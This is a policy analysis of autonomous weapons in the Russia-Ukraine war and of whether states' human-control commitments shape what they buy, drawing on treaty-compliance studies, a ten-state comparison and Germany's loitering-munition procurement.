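| Near Bakhmut, 2024 | Ukraine | The area, for ten quadcopters | Anything it detected there | One drone developer's account |
| Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026 | Russia | A petrol station | An object at the station, probably propane tanks | Wreckage and software, examined by Ukrainian experts |
| Crimea, by July 2026 | Ukraine | Not public | Its targets, with no radio link | Fedorov's statement |

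The developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said of the Bakhmut drones that "everything it sees will be killed". Operators later flew other drones into the zone and found that the ten had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. CSIS concluded from its interviews that true autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), another American think tank, found in June 2025 that drones using machine learning still generally needed an operator to identify the target. Both findings could be right about the war as a whole even if the secret test of ten drones took place. Fedorov's account is better evidence because he had run the ministry until that month. He also said that Ukraine had not put the Crimean drone into mass production.

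The Zaporizhzhia strike killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Investigators found that the Molniya drones used against the city had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of the six or so drones in the group was transmitting. The drones carried Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The computer alone is weak evidence of autonomous targeting, since a drone can use one merely to navigate by comparing terrain with stored images. Unencrypted code is stronger evidence, because the Ukrainian experts say it listed the types of object the drone was trained to attack. Ukraine has an obvious interest in this finding, and the New York Times photographed the computers from two other drones, not the one that killed people. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product.

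Whether this drone was an autonomous weapon depends on what counts as its target. If the target was a propane tank, the machine selected it, but if it was the petrol station, a person did. In the second case, a lawyer using the Pentagon's definitions could argue that the tanks there were a specific group of targets chosen by an operator. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

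The deaths came from a more ordinary failure. The Insider reports that the drone couldn't get around a building near the station and exploded beside it. A pilot with a working video link might have steered past the building and would then have hit the propane, so human approval in the last seconds would probably not have saved anyone. A human decision not to send explosive drones at a petrol station in a city would have prevented the deaths. Limits on the place and type of target, of the kind the Red Cross wants, address that decision more directly than having a person watch the final approach.

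### What changed in step, and what didn't

Each side adapts to the other within months. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* reports that Ukraine's military expects to need even faster innovation in 2027. Russian jammers made lock-on worth buying. Decoys and camouflage then forced Ukrainian engineers to keep retraining their recognition software on new footage. Enemies can copy captured hardware within weeks, so Ukrainian firms encrypt the software, a step the makers of the captured Molniya evidently did not take. Ukraine increasingly relies on interceptor drones to stop incoming drones. Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptors that, Small Wars Journal reports, needs people only at the last step, "for now".

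Training and buying have moved almost as fast. Soldiers can learn to use a drone with autonomous features in half an hour to a day, and drone pilot schools now teach both manual and AI-assisted flying. The defence ministry registers guidance modules as separate products, which speeds up purchases. Fedorov told Kramer that the share of the weapons budget going to drones and other technological weapons rose from 60 to 90 per cent during his six months as minister.

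Ukraine's military leadership has been less stable. President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed Fedorov in July 2026 and then, after protests, the top general who had feuded with him. The two had disagreed more about infantry assaults, contracts and how far robots could replace soldiers than about whether a person should approve each strike. Fedorov said his dismissal might slow the overhaul but couldn't stop it. By late September he had launched a private initiative, the "Army of Robots". *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative* (Farrell, 2026) describes it as an attempt to replace people on the battlefield.

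The rules on human control have hardly changed. Ukraine's requirement to verify targets was still in force in August 2026, after the tests in Crimea. The ministry may have exempted tests from the rule, or the rule may apply only to interceptors, since its reported wording refers to interception. Russia has announced no change to its 2022 concept.

### Matching the enemy or copying what works

A learning army waits for results, while a competing one may adopt a weapon before anyone has shown that it works.

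Lock-on spread largely through learning. Pilots could see on video whether a strike succeeded, the gain was large, and Ukraine began its bulk purchase after the advantage had become clear. On the Russian side, the head of the defence ministry's AI department told TASS (2022), six months into the invasion, that troops were sending back the information needed to make weapons smarter. Although he had every reason to sound confident, he was describing learning from battlefield experience.

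The push for drones that choose their own targets looks more like competition. dev.ua's *The next stage of war will be associated with AI* reports that Fedorov, while still minister, expected Russia to eventually counter Ukraine's mid-range strikes and thought cheap drones able to find their own targets would have to come next. He was planning for a countermeasure that didn't yet exist. In another interview, with Kramer for *Enter the killer robots*, he said, "Autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons." That is an argument about deterrence, and it doesn't depend on hit rates. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2022) noted that before the invasion, analysts often attributed Russia's interest in AI weapons to a race with the United States and China, so Moscow may be competing with more than one rival.

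The dates don't establish whether one army copied the other. Ukraine says that Russia began testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia in May 2026, about two years after the reported test at Bakhmut. That was enough time for imitation, but both armies face heavy jamming and can buy the same small computers through resellers, so they could also have reached the same design separately.

An army also learns less from a drone that has no link to its operator. An FPV pilot's video shows what the drone hit, including a wrong target. Nobody watched the Bakhmut drones select targets, and people learned the outcome only by sending other drones afterwards. An army in this position will probably notice when its weapons fail to explode but may never learn that one killed a bystander. The Ukrainians who examined the Zaporizhzhia wreckage may know more about that drone's mistakes than the Russian unit that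 launched it.

### What travelled abroad

Foreign companies have taken lessons from the war more visibly than foreign armies. Skydio, an American drone maker, found that its older X2 was easy to jam because it used fixed frequencies. Its staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned in a new model, the X10D. The company has sent about a thousand drones to Ukraine. Shield AI, another American firm, tested its V-BAT reconnaissance aircraft against seven jammers at once in 2024. Both the X10D and the V-BAT are mainly for finding targets. Swift Beat, a company founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, supplies the Khartiia brigade with an attack drone called Bumblebee. LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reports that the drone's AI can pick a particular target out of a base and complete the attack with or without a pilot.

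In March 2026 Ukraine also began letting companies from allied countries train AI models on millions of its annotated battlefield videos. The ministry justified this by the need to compete with Russia, according to The New York Times' *Ukraine to Make Drone Videos Available for Training A.I. Models* (2026). About 20 companies had shown interest in the programme, called Avenger Labs, at the time of the article. The article reports that companies must give Ukraine the models they build from the data, but it mentions no requirement that a person approve the attacks those models guide.

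Fedorov's aides said the technology focused mostly on identifying equipment, not soldiers. But the library includes footage of people running and hiding as drones close in, which a company could use to train software that finds people. The Red Cross wants to prohibit target profiles of this kind. Even without such misuse, a foreign army that buys a model also acquires its makers' choices about what to label as a target.

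Some human control is built into the product. With The Fourth Law's switch, a pilot has to find the target first, whatever the buyer's own doctrine requires. The company plans to remove this requirement eventually. Its road map ends with drones that take off, fly to a point on a map, find and attack a target and return without a pilot.

Among governments, the clearest link is Britain's June 2026 staff letter, which cited Ukraine's experience and left out human control. Britain already had stricter written rules than Ukraine, so Ukraine's influence, if any, was to add urgency.

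### How much two armies at war can show

The case is good evidence that pressure can change what an army does while its declarations stay the same, although this applies much more to Ukraine than to Russia. Ukraine's rule has some content, and a former minister described tests that seem to go against it. Russia's commitment is so loose that almost no weapon could contradict it. A study that looked only for gaps between words and practice would therefore rate Russia as more consistent, which is a reason to check how much a commitment demands before praising a state for keeping it.

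The gap in Ukraine is also narrower than talk of killer robots suggests. Meduza reported that, as of August 2026, both armies used machine vision at scale only to lock onto targets an operator had already chosen. This fits Ukraine's declared position and most versions of human control discussed in Geneva, at least when the operator's judgement is recent. After four years of heavy losses and constant jamming, neither side is known to have made machine selection of targets its normal way of fighting. Unreliable software may explain this better than the rules do, and if so, the restraint will weaken as the software improves.

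The war is a poor guide to how countries like Portugal or Brazil will behave. Few states fight an invader who outnumbers them, and armies at peace have time for the tests and legal reviews that a front-line workshop skips. Russia and Ukraine are also not fully independent cases, because they share one front, the same kinds of jammer and the same commercial chips. The war is a better guide to states that expect to fight Russia, several of which have already begun leaving the landmine treaty.

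It would be a sharper test if Ukraine mass-produced the Crimean drone. The ministry would then have to rewrite its rule on verifying targets, exempt the drone, or ignore the rule. Other governments would probably hear only about a rewrite.

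## Do commitments predict what states buy?

Ukraine tested drones that pick their own targets when its rules seemed to forbid them, but it was fighting an invasion. Most governments buy weapons in peacetime and take years to do it, so a human-control commitment has a better chance of affecting what they choose.

The claim to test is that, of two states with equal wealth, equal threats and equally capable arms industries, the one with the stronger commitment will acquire fewer autonomous weapons or more restrained ones. "Fewer" and "more restrained" are separate predictions, because a government could buy just as many drones as its neighbour but insist that each one wait for an operator. As an equation:

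*autonomy acquired = a + b × commitment + c × wealth + d × threat + e × industry*

Even if *b* is negative, as claimed, commitments might predict purchases without affecting them. A government's dislike of autonomous weapons may lead it both to make the commitment and to decide against buying them.

### Why the raw comparison misleads

Costa Rica hosted the Belén conference and wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. It abolished its army in 1948, so it would own no such weapons even if it opposed a treaty.

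Commitments can look effective when they have no effect if many of the states that make them, like Costa Rica, have no arms industry. Suppose that 60 of 100 states have made strong commitments, and that 10 of those 60 have an arms industry, compared with 30 of the other 40. Suppose also that half of the states with an industry acquire an autonomous weapon and a tenth of the rest do, whether or not they have made a commitment. Then 10 of the 60 committed states (17 per cent) own one, compared with 16 of the other 40 (40 per cent). A researcher who compared only these two rates would attribute the 23-point gap to commitments, when it comes entirely from the smaller share of committed states that have an arms industry.

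Purchases can also shape commitments. Israel was selling the Harpy, a radar-hunting drone, in the 1990s, long before anyone asked governments for commitments on autonomous weapons. Paul Scharre lists Chile, China, India, South Korea and Türkiye as buyers. A government that already owns such a weapon has good reason to oppose rules against it, or to word its commitment so that it permits the weapon.

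### What studies of treaties found

Scholars of international law have argued about the same problem for two decades, with much better data. Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) compared 166 countries over nearly forty years in five areas of human rights law. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better records than those that hadn't, though many ratifiers broke their obligations. Once Hathaway controlled for other influences, ratification was fairly often associated with worse ratings than expected, except in full democracies, where it was associated with better practices.

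Hathaway's explanation is that a treaty both binds a government and lets it declare where it stands. If nobody monitors the government closely, it gets credit for the declaration and may face less pressure to change. This should worry supporters of human-control commitments, because making one is easier than ratifying a treaty and compliance is often harder to check.

Another dispute is over how much states change their behaviour after signing Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, in which they promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions such as imports. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used yearly data on up to 133 states from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations (26 per cent) and non-signatories in 1,326 of 1,746 (76 per cent), a raw gap of 50 points. Beth Simmons had earlier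 controlled for measurable differences between the two groups and estimated that signing accounted for up to 27 points. Von Stein also allowed for unmeasured differences, such as a government's commitment to sound policy, and estimated an effect of 13 points.

Her best evidence is that, among states that eventually signed, the share restricting payments dropped from 70 to 31 per cent about four years before signature. The Fund also encouraged members to sign only once they had largely removed their restrictions. On this view, the treaty mostly screens for states that would have complied anyway. Comparing signatories with non-signatories is then like judging a drug by comparing people who chose to take it with people who didn't.

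Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen out governments that don't expect to comply and constrain those that sign. Having staked their reputation, signatories try harder to keep the promise when breaking it becomes tempting. A government may also change its policy early because it plans to sign, so the treaty deserves some credit for that change too. Simmons and Hopkins found that von Stein had changed several parts of the model at once. Correcting for selection alone lowered the estimated effect only from 13.7 to 9.8 points in the first year after a state's last restriction, and from 16.4 to 12.9 in the next. When they matched signatories with similar non-signatories, they got effects close to Simmons's original ones.

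The reply's logic is convincing, and the statistical dispute matters less here than what both sides accept. Even the more generous estimate is only about half of the raw gap. Human-control commitments are also a harder case, because no institution inspects a state's weapons before accepting its commitment, the way the Fund inspected payment rules. Simmons and Hopkins expect ratification to screen well because it is politically harder than announcing a policy, but most human-control commitments are policy announcements.

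The study closest to weapons is Jennifer Erickson's book *Dangerous Trade*, which *Roundtable 9-14* (Wohlforth, Busby and colleagues, 2017) discusses. Erickson examined 22 leading arms exporters from 1981 to 2010 and conducted 67 interviews. All except Russia and China supported the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates sales of conventional weapons. For most of the period, though, the exporters' sales followed economic and strategic interests regardless of the buyer's human rights record. Erickson concludes that democracies promised restraint to protect their reputations and kept the promise mainly when they risked a scandal, which requires both open records and active campaigners. Joshua Busby objects that the treaty didn't yet exist in the years she studied, so it is unclear what counted as compliance.

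If Erickson is right, states are unlikely to comply with commitments on autonomous weapons. Journalists can photograph an exported rifle in the wrong hands, but a drone rarely leaves evidence of its targeting mode. The Zaporizhzhia wreckage was an exception. Better data might not settle whether commitments predict what states buy. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 quantitative studies of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty that reached differing results, even though it is far easier to find out who has nuclear weapons than who has drones that choose their own targets.

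### Ten states side by side

Automated Decision Research keeps two public databases that a researcher would want to combine. One records states' positions on a treaty. The other, according to Stop Killer Robots, covers existing and announced weapons whose features might be informative about autonomy.

Treaty support and weapons lists are both imperfect measures for testing whether commitments predict purchases. Treaty support is a rough measure of commitment to human control. Britain, for example, has detailed rules but has not asked for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots (2024), which summarizes governments' submissions to the UN, warns that its short entries can't reflect the full nuance of a position. A weapon's presence on a list doesn't prove that it is autonomous. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2021) presents ten systems, including a small loitering munition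 and an uncrewed boat, as examples to inform thinking. A researcher would still have to find out who bought each weapon and which mode they use.

The table below is illustrative. It covers ten hand-picked states, coded by judgement from public information under these rules:

- **Commitment** is strong if the state has asked for binding international rules on autonomous weapons, moderate if it has only joined the American declaration of 2023, and weak if it has done neither.
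- **Threat** is high if the state has exchanged fire with another state's forces in or near its own territory since 2010.
- **Automatic defences** are guns or missiles that can detect and fire at incoming weapons while a person supervises.
- **Searching drone** means a loitering munition that can find and attack targets without approval for each one. "None known" may mean only that the purchase is secret.

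| State | Commitment | Threat | Automatic defences | Searching drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | Strong | Low | No | None known |
| New Zealand | Strong | Low | Yes | None known |
| Chile | Strong | Low | Yes | Harpy |
| Germany | Strong | Low | Yes | None known |
| Pakistan | Strong | High | Yes | None known |
| Britain | Moderate | Low | Yes | None known |
| South Korea | Moderate | High | Yes | Harpy |
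| Türkiye | Moderate | High | Yes | Harpy; possibly Kargu-2 |
| India | Weak | High | Yes | Harpy |
| Israel | Weak | High | Yes | Harpy |

One of the five strongly committed states owns a searching drone, compared with four of the other five. This is weak evidence for the claim because threat predicts ownership equally well. Four of the five high-threat states own one, compared with one of the five low-threat states. The two predictors overlap because the states that face enemies mostly avoid strong commitments.

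Only Pakistan and Britain break the pattern. Pakistan faces a high threat but has a strong commitment and no known searching drone, which favours the claim that commitments predict purchases. Britain faces a low threat and has a weaker commitment, but it has no known searching drone either, which favours the threat explanation. Two states are too few to settle the question, and Pakistan would no longer support the claim if it had secretly bought such a drone.

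Chile's ownership of the Harpy also conflicts less with its support for a treaty than it seems to. In 2018 Chile, Austria and Brazil recommended negotiating a treaty to ensure meaningful human control, according to Human Rights Watch. The Harpy attacks radars, so Chile could probably keep it under the Red Cross proposal, with limits on where and for how long it searches for targets.

The coding leaves out missiles and shells that search for a target only briefly, such as Britain's Brimstone missile, which can look for armoured vehicles in an area its crew has chosen, and Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell, whose submunitions search a much smaller area. If these weapons counted, Britain and Germany would both be coded as owning a searching weapon. Two of the five strongly committed states would then own one, compared with all of the other five, so the gap by commitment would be as wide as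 before. The gap by threat would shrink, with four of the five high-threat states and three of the five low-threat states owning one. Changing this one coding choice would therefore break the tie in favour of commitment.

### Three arms makers with different promises

South Korea, Türkiye and Israel make a fairer comparison, because all three face armed enemies, build advanced weapons and bought or made the Harpy. Their commitments differ considerably.

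**South Korea** has the strongest commitment of the three. It co-founded the summits on responsible military AI, signed the American declaration, and has neither opposed nor abstained on the annual UN resolutions on autonomous weapons. It also takes great interest in the wording. By the last Friday of the September 2026 talks, only South Korea, Russia and the United States had spoken ten or more times, according to Automated Decision Research. But Human Rights Watch lists it among the states investing heavily in autonomous weapons.

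South Korea's best-known system is the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that a Samsung company developed for the border with North Korea. The gun uses cameras and heat sensors to detect people. Accounts conflict on whether it can fire without a person's approval, though the armed forces have said that a soldier makes the decision. SIPRI (2017) lists robotic sentry weapons as a separate category in its survey of autonomy, alongside air defences and loitering weapons.

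A second Korean sentry gun, the Super aEgis II, could originally fire automatically, engineers at its maker, DoDAAM, told the BBC in 2015. They said customers asked for safeguards because they feared mistakes, and an operator then had to unlock the gun before it could shoot. By the engineers' account, this restraint came from buyers' worries about reliability, so it may not last as the software improves.

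**Türkiye** has a weaker and more qualified commitment. It signed the American declaration, has told the UN that weapons without meaningful human control are undesirable, and has abstained on every autonomous weapons resolution. The state-controlled company STM makes the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that dives on its target. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that the Kargu-2 and other drones had hunted down retreating fighters the year before. The panel said operators had programmed these weapons to attack without a data link, a capability it called "fire, forget and find." STM's chief executive replied that the drone can't attack unless an operator presses the button. The panel didn't show that any drone had selected a person to attack without an operator.

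Even if the panel was right, Türkiye's interpretation of human control still allows the weapon, because its statement for the record in Geneva permits autonomous functions within parameters that someone authorised earlier. This is equally consistent with Türkiye keeping its commitment and with Türkiye having worded it to protect an export.

Israel has the weakest commitment. It did not join the American declaration, and in 2025 it voted against the UN resolution. It is also the leading exporter of drones that search for targets. In the best-documented case of foreign interference in that trade, Washington pressed Israel in 2004 and 2005 not to upgrade the Harpy drones it had sold to China. Washington was worried about China owning them, not about human control.

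Israel's most disputed recent system is Lavender, which is software and not an autonomous weapon. Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024) cites an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call into Lavender, which reportedly picked out people in Gaza as targets with "little human oversight". The investigation's sources said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name. Israel's military disputed this and called Lavender a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence. Undark adds that Israel has reportedly used autonomous drones from the Israeli company Elbit Systems in battle. A table that counts only weapons would omit Lavender, although it may have affected civilians in Gaza more than any drone.

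The three states' commitments therefore differ much more than their arsenals do. If commitments greatly reduced purchases, South Korea's arsenal should differ from Israel's, but both include the Harpy. Commitments may still affect how an army configures its weapons. South Korea's stated practice of leaving the decision to a soldier fits that idea, but there is no comparable public evidence on how the other two configure theirs.

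### Germany changes its purchases but not its promise

Following one state over time also holds wealth and industry roughly constant. German governments have rejected weapons outside human control since 2018. For much of that time, many lawmakers, including Social Democrats, were wary of arming drones at all (Defense News, 2026).

In April 2025 the German armed forces bought two loitering munitions for testing, Helsing's HX-2 and Stark's Virtus, according to Calibre Defence. The Jerusalem Post reports that Virtus missed both of its strikes at an exercise in Kenya that November, with one aircraft catching fire on impact after a battery fault, and that it had failed twice in Germany days before. The parliamentary budget committee still approved orders for both munitions on 25 February 2026. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*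 puts the orders at 4,300 HX-2 and 2,200 Virtus, for about €270 million per order. That is roughly €63,000 per HX-2 and €123,000 per Virtus, if the totals cover only the drones. The defence ministry then asked for money for a third type, from Rheinmetall. Tassev's *Frische Milliarden für Rheinmetall* (2026) gives the background.

The commitment didn't stop Germany from buying drones. Russia's invasion of Ukraine explains the timing far better than the commitment does, and the drones are going first to the German brigade in Lithuania. The Social Democrat Andreas Schwarz told Defense News, "We have to adapt to the realities that exist in the world."

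Parliament did restrain the purchase. The ministry had envisaged contracts worth up to €4.3 billion, according to DroneXL (2026), and the committee capped spending at €1 billion per maker and required fresh approval for more. It also added reporting duties and clauses that let the government cancel if a drone fails its qualification tests. But these conditions deal with cost and technical performance. The Greens raised the sharpest public objection, which concerned the American investor Peter Thiel's stake in Stark. IMI, a German group critical of the military, complained before the vote that people were discussing whether the drones worked and hardly debating the weapons themselves.

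There was also some pressure to loosen human control. In a written question printed by the Bundestag, members of the far-right AfD asked how the government would keep weapons effective against large drone swarms, where they expected significant human control to be impossible.

The promise may have influenced which kind of drone Germany bought. DW's *Budget panel approves drone deal for Lithuania brigade* (2026) describes drones that hover until an operator orders the attack, and Defense News reports that the software proposes targets for a person to clear. According to MilitaryLeak (2025), the HX-2 can also strike without a continuous signal, and a human stays "in or on the loop" for critical decisions. Those are very different arrangements, and a person on the loop can't stop a drone that has lost its signal. If the operator approves the target before the link fails, the HX-2 does what Ukrainian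 drones do with a marked truck. Ukraine adopted that arrangement in wartime without a German-style commitment, so the design alone can't show that Germany's promise made a difference.

By late November 2026 both drones had hit hard targets with live warheads, but the government could order them in quantity only after full qualification (Großwald, *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification*, 2026). Other European states are buying too. In December a reconnaissance regiment became the first Danish unit to finish training on Virtus, according to hartpunkt's *Dänische Aufklärungstruppe führt Loitering-Munition-System Virtus ein* (2026). Grantland and colleagues describe a €50 million French contract with Airbus to build AI into weapons, communications and cybersecurity systems.

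### Where a commitment can reach the money

The European Defence Fund provides the clearest European link between a commitment and a budget. It has about €7.3 billion for joint research and development from 2021 to 2027. Its founding regulation, adopted in 2021, bars funding for the development of lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over decisions to select and engage targets in strikes against humans. It still allows funding for early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures.

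The fund's rule is a legal condition on spending, which makes it stronger than anything in the voluntary declarations, but it is narrow. The regulation requires only the possibility of control, so a drone that hunts soldiers could qualify if it had an approval switch, and the army that buys it could later leave the switch off. It is unclear whether the rule covers a drone that hunts tanks, since tanks have people in them. The fund also doesn't govern what ministries buy with their own money, such as the HX-2. Germany alone spent €90.6 billion on defence in 2024, about twelve times the fund's budget for all seven years.

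Parties to Additional Protocol I should legally review every new weapon they buy. South Korea is a party, while Israel and Türkiye are not. Reviewers assess whether a weapon is lawful, so they enforce human control only if their state regards it as a legal requirement. Austrian lawyers might reject a drone for lacking human control, while a government that shares Türkiye's reading of the law has no separate human-control rule to apply. States seldom publish the results of these reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether one has ever stopped an autonomous weapon.

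Contracts could do more to enforce human-control commitments. A ministry that intended to keep its promise could require that a drone never attack without an operator's confirmation and that it abort if the link fails before the operator confirms. The ministry could then test the drone under jamming and cancel the order if it kept seeking targets after losing the link. Germany's contracts already include qualification tests and a right to withdraw. Adding a test of human control would cost little compared with the orders themselves, though it would rule out some of the weapon's uses under heavy jamming.

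Suppliers can also set limits on use, but they have trouble enforcing them against a government. Grantland and colleagues report that American forces used Anthropic's Claude in the operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, although the company's terms forbid using it for violent ends. The details of Claude's role are unconfirmed.

### Whether use sets the standard

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, two scholars of international relations, argue that armies often create standards by designing, testing and using weapons, before governments state any. In their view, a role for humans can become "appropriate" because operators and engineers have got used to it, even if nobody debates it in Geneva. The discussion above assumes the opposite order, in which governments first state a standard and then follow it or don't.

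Air defence is their main example. Bode developed it further with Tom Watts, whose evidence to the UK Parliament (Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*) describes their study of automated functions in air defence systems. Missiles became faster, so navies and armies let machines detect, track and finally fire, while operators went from choosing targets to vetoing them. Each generation of equipment became the accepted baseline for the next. Bode and Watts argue that the operator's veto is often not meaningful, because operators lack a working knowledge of the system, a clear view of the situation, and time to question the machine. The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 are a standard example. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* extends Bode and Watts's study to attack drones.

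A fair amount of evidence supports this view. Nine of the ten states in the table own automatic defences, whatever they have promised, and the tenth has no army. Only after these weapons existed did officials write rules and proposals to accommodate them, including the American directive's exemptions, the two-tier treaty and Britain's account of human involvement.

But widespread use of a weapon does not always prevent a later ban. Armies around the world routinely laid anti-personnel mines for decades before most states signed a treaty against them. Air defence may also be a special case, because it fires at missiles and aircraft, usually in a small area and for a short time. A government can accept that without accepting a drone that searches a town for people. The American directive makes the same distinction by exempting only defences that fire at equipment.

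A deeper objection is that the theory can become circular, because no army can break a standard set by whatever armies do. Bode and Huelss need evidence, separate from the practice itself, that people have come to accept it. One possible source is how governments and companies react to reports that a machine chose its own target. STM denied that the Kargu-2 could do so, Israel disputed the account of Lavender, and Kyiv has not confirmed the Bakhmut test. People rarely deny what everyone already accepts, so the older expectation of human control evidently still has some influence. But Mykhailo Fedorov described the Crimean drones openly in July 2026. If more officials do the same without feeling a need to justify themselves, Bode and Huelss will have the stronger argument.
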